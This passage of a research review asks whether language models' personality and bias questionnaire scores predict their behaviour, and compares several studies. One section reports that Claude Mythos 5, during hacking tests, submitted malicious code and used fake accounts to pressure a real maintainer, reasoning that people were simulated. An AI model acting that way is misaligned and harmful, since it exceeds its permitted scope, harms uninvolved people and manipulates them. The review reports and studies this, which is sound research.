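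Researchers could also train copies of a model to give more cautious advice, then check whether the copies became less likely to recommend novelty and excitement in unrelated situations. If they did, the conflict between security and stimulation would be affecting the model's own choices, and there would be much less difference between knowing about the conflict and having the values. Song and colleagues made a related comparison between base and instruction-tuned versions of four models. Tuning changed the values expressed in the models' likely responses in broadly similar ways across all four, but these changes were almost unrelated to the changes in the models' questionnaire scores.

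## Whether test scores predict what models do

On Cronbach and Meehl's account, the meaning of agreeableness includes how agreeable people tend to behave. If a model's agreeableness score doesn't predict at all how it treats users, the score doesn't mean what it would mean for a person, however reliable the questionnaire is. But people's scores don't predict their behaviour very well, so before judging models we need to know how well scores predict behaviour in people.

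### How well people's scores predict their behaviour

In people, broad traits such as extraversion rarely correlate with a specific behaviour at more than about .20, according to the meta-analyses (which pool many studies) cited in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. A correlation of .20 explains 4% of the variance, and if we picked two people at random, the one with the higher trait score would also show more of the behaviour about 56% of the time. People's stated intentions to do a specific thing correlate with doing it at about .47, which would put two people in the right order about 66% of the time. Zhao and colleagues give a correlation of about .30 between traits and closely matching behaviour.

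Traits predict single acts badly because any one act also depends on many other things. They predict averages better. Suppose each act correlates with a trait at .20, and different acts correlate with one another at .10. The trait's correlation with the average of k acts is then

correlation = .20 × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × .10)

With 25 acts, the correlation is .54. An agreeableness score may therefore be a weak predictor of whether someone helps a stranger today, but a much better predictor of how helpful they are over a month.

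### Six traits and five measures of behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* is the best-known test of whether models' scores predict their behaviour. It covered 12 instruction-tuned models, from the small Qwen2.5 1.5B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models answered the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. They also did four tasks adapted from psychology experiments, which gave five measures of behaviour. The researchers used published studies of people to predict which traits would raise or lower each measure.

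| Measure | What the model did | Traits expected to raise it | Traits expected to lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over, knowing that a bad card would cost points and end the game | Openness, extraversion | Conscientiousness, agreeableness, self-regulation |
| Stereotyping | Assigned words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups | Extraversion, neuroticism | The other four |
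| Overconfidence | Answered factual questions and rated its confidence | Extraversion, neuroticism | The other four |
| Inconsistency | Rated its confidence in the same answers again | Neuroticism | The other five |
| Sycophancy | Judged a moral dilemma, then judged it again after a user disagreed | Extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism, self-regulation | Openness |

On the questionnaires, instruction-tuned models' self-regulation scores rose with conscientiousness and agreeableness and fell with neuroticism, as they do in people. These relations were weaker or absent in base models.

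The links between traits and behaviour were much less humanlike. Only about 24% were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction expected from people, where chance would give 50%. Larger models did somewhat better. Counting all links, significant or not, GPT-4o matched the human direction 68% of the time and Qwen3 235B 82%, but only Qwen's result was clearly better than chance.

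Only 24% of the associations were significant, but this is weak evidence that models differ from people, because each model was run only 27 times. If a trait correlated with a behaviour at .20, a sample of 27 independent runs would give a significant result only about 17% of the time. About 99% of those significant results would be in the right direction, however, so the observed 52% is stronger evidence of a difference.

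This calculation assumes that a model's traits vary between runs, but there is little reason to think they did. The runs differed only in temperature, random seed and a short default instruction, such as "You are a helpful assistant". The researchers also analysed all 12 models together, which is closer to how psychologists compare people. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, models with higher neuroticism scores were less sycophantic. Agreeableness was not significantly related to sycophancy. However, 12 models are too few to separate the effects of six traits.

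The study also had no human participants, and its predictions covered only the direction of each relation. So we don't know how strongly people's questionnaire scores would have predicted their choices on these tasks.

### What persona prompts changed

The researchers then gave the models personas that were either agreeable or high in self-regulation, and tested whether they could tell from the models' scores which ones had a persona. This was easy with self-reports. In one analysis, a one-standard-deviation rise in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a model had the agreeable persona by about 50, while the same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by only 1.03.

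The agreeable persona significantly affected sycophancy with at least one of the three prompt styles tested, but the effect was small and inconsistent. The self-regulation persona did not significantly affect risk-taking with any of the three, although it strongly raised the models' self-reported self-regulation and raised their self-reported conscientiousness even more.

Serapio-García and colleagues found that prompted traits did change the social media updates models wrote, but their task was very different. Describing someone as talkative and energetic gives a model a good idea of how their status updates should sound. It is much less clear whether someone described as "agreeable, supportive, compassionate" should change their mind about a moral dilemma, since compassionate people can have firm moral views. Some of the research behind the prediction about sycophancy also studied people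 trying to impress interviewers. The weak effect on sycophancy therefore shows that a large change in a model's questionnaire score can come with little change in a behaviour that researchers expected the trait to affect, but not that personas never change behaviour.

### Tests of sexism, racism and morality

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* used tasks closer to what people ask chatbots to do. The researchers gave 17 models a 22-item test of sexism, an eight-item test of racism and the 30-item moral foundations questionnaire, treating each model as one respondent.

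The models' answers were moderately reliable. When the researchers reworded the items, most models changed their answers about as often as a sample of 144 people did. Reversing the order of the answer options changed more answers. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19% of its answers on the sexism test, and Gemma 3 1B kept none on the racism test.

The tests correlated with one another roughly as they do in people. Models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism (a correlation of .47). Models that valued authority more tended to show more benevolent sexism, the belief that women are pure and need men's protection (.43), and those that valued fairness more tended to show less hostile sexism (−.37). The researchers see this as confirmation of the tests' convergent validity, but with only 17 models, the 95% confidence intervals for all three correlations include zero.

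The researchers then compared the scores with three kinds of behaviour:

- **Sexism:** each model wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted stereotypically male and female words.
- **Racism:** each model recommended neighbourhoods to users who said they were Black or white, and the researchers compared how well-off those neighbourhoods were.
- **Morality:** each model gave advice on 227 dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice supported the relevant moral foundation.

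The correlations between test scores and behaviour were negative or only weakly positive for all three constructs. For sexism and racism they were negative, so models that appeared less prejudiced on the tests tended to show more bias in the tasks. Using the tests to choose the fairest model might have given worse results than choosing at random.

The researchers suggest that blunt items such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger models' safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. Model size could also explain some of the results for racism. Within model families, larger models tended to give less racist answers on the test but recommend worse neighbourhoods to Black users than to white users. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, the gap between the neighbourhoods recommended to the two groups rose from 0.86 in the smallest model to 3.21 in the largest, on an index that adds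 up seven measures such as income and unemployment. Larger models may know more about which statements are unacceptable and about who lives in which neighbourhood. Their recommendations would still be harmful, but they might not come from the resentment that the racism test measures in people.

The measure of sexism has a more basic problem. The published list of stereotypically female words includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so a letter that says "her work" and "her colleagues" gets two points for "her" that the same letter about a man would not get for "his". This may be one reason all 16 models in this part of the study appeared sexist. Their scores were fairly consistent across repeated runs, with a reliability of about .83 judging by the published figures, so random noise isn't the main problem.

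### Answering a questionnaire and answering a user

Song and colleagues avoided some of these problems by measuring the same constructs in both settings. They ranked each model's values and Big Five traits by its questionnaire scores, and again by how likely it was to write the replies in Value Portrait. The table shows how well the methods agreed on which values or traits were strongest in a model, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

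| Comparison | Values | Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Long questionnaire and short questionnaire | .74 | .77 |
| Long questionnaire and likely replies | .31 | .26 |
| Short questionnaire and likely replies | .28 | .11 |

The first row is a generous standard, because the short questionnaires mostly reuse items from the long ones. The Big Five results are very noisy, because chance can easily change a ranking of only five traits. Agreement between the short questionnaire and the likely replies ranged from −.80 in one model to .90 in another. The figures for values are more informative, and suggest that the questionnaires only weakly predict what models are likely to write.

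Song and colleagues found that people did rate replies as closer to their own thoughts when the replies matched their questionnaire scores. They tested this on people whose answers they had not used to link the replies to values and traits. But these ratings are another kind of self-report, and the study did not measure what people would actually have written. The human result may therefore make questionnaires look better at predicting behaviour than they are.

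Song and colleagues reworded questionnaire items to make it less obvious what the items measured, which affected the BFI more than the values questionnaire. For example, they changed "is talkative" to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The share of variation in BFI answers explained by trait fell from 49% to 24%. But on average, the models' scores on the reworded questionnaires matched the replies they were likely to write more closely. Some of the consistency that makes a questionnaire look good may therefore come from models recognising the trait being measured, and that doesn't help predict what they do.

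Demographic personas produced a similar gap. Song and colleagues told seven models to answer as, for example, an older person or a left-wing person, and compared the resulting changes in values with differences between groups in a large European survey. On a similarity scale where 1 means the changes point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated, the models averaged .60 for the long values questionnaire but −.03 for the likely replies. Even on the questionnaires, the models' values changed at least three times as much as the human groups differed. The survey also measured people's values with a questionnaire, so it can't show how much an older person's advice differs from a younger person's.

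### A model that knew an action was harmful

Models' statements and actions can also differ outside personality tests. In July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model targeted real people unconnected to the test. It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). No real-world harm resulted.

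Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. While working on the task, it often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people were simulated. The model may therefore have judged the situation differently when asked about it than when acting in it. The same risk applies to questionnaires, because models answer them outside the situations in which the behaviour occurs.

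### Asking about one behaviour at a time

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, a later paper by the same team as *The Personality Illusion*, tested one of the main objections to that study, that Big Five traits are too broad to predict specific behaviours even in people. It added items about the tasks themselves, such as "I intend to flip cards carefully", based on a theory that human behaviour follows from attitudes and intentions. It gave 11 models these items and the BFI, along with much the same four tasks as the earlier study.

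When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the new items predicted behaviour well. They correlated with it at .67 for honesty about confidence, .47 for sycophancy and .22 for risk-taking. The average was .40, close to the human figure for intentions. The best Big Five traits correlated with behaviour at only .06 to .07. The human ceiling is .20, but the gap is smaller than it sounds, and the estimates are imprecise. For example, the 95% confidence interval for neuroticism and risk-taking ran from −.10 to .15.

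But the new items may have influenced the behaviour they predicted. Each version of the questionnaire described one of two opposite policies, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains, and models tended to adopt the policy they had just been asked about. The average correlation also varied greatly between models; it was .75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Separate conversations are a better test of a lasting disposition, and across them the relation held for honesty and stereotyping but disappeared for sycophancy. The settings that made a model more sycophantic in one conversation didn't do so in another, so no questionnaire could have predicted those differences. This analysis covered only variation within each model, so models could still differ from one another in average sycophancy.

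When a model expressed a stronger intention to sort words without bias, it gave more stereotyped answers, with a correlation of −.59 in the shared conversation. A user who trusted that statement would expect the opposite. The researchers count this result as a success for the theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But people's stated and implicit biases usually correlate only weakly, at about .15 to .25.

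More specific items are therefore not enough on their own, as Contreras also found with items about how AI assistants behave.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test would give people and models the same questionnaires and tasks, then compare how well scores predict behaviour in each group. None of these studies had people do the behavioural tasks. If people's agreeableness scores also didn't predict sycophancy on moral dilemmas, we would attribute the failure in models to the task rather than to the models.

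The test should also compare many models rather than repeated runs of a few. Researchers would need about 194 unrelated models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .20. Zierahn and colleagues tested 244 models, but many were closely related. Averaging each model's behaviour over many situations would greatly reduce the number needed. If the average of 25 acts correlated with the trait at .54, as in the earlier example, about 25 unrelated models would be enough.

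The situations should be varied and relevant to the trait. For agreeableness, they could include an angry customer, a request for feedback on a bad poem and a negotiation with another agent. Researchers should run each one in a separate conversation from the questionnaire and repeat some to check whether the behaviour is stable. If a task has fixed options, they should also vary which option shows more of the trait, since Meyer and colleagues found response bias in behavioural tasks as well as questionnaires.

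Finally, the researchers should say in advance what the scores should not predict. An agreeableness score that predicts patience with an angry customer is evidence that the trait means something similar in models and people. But if the same score predicts accuracy on maths problems equally well, it may only show which models had better training.
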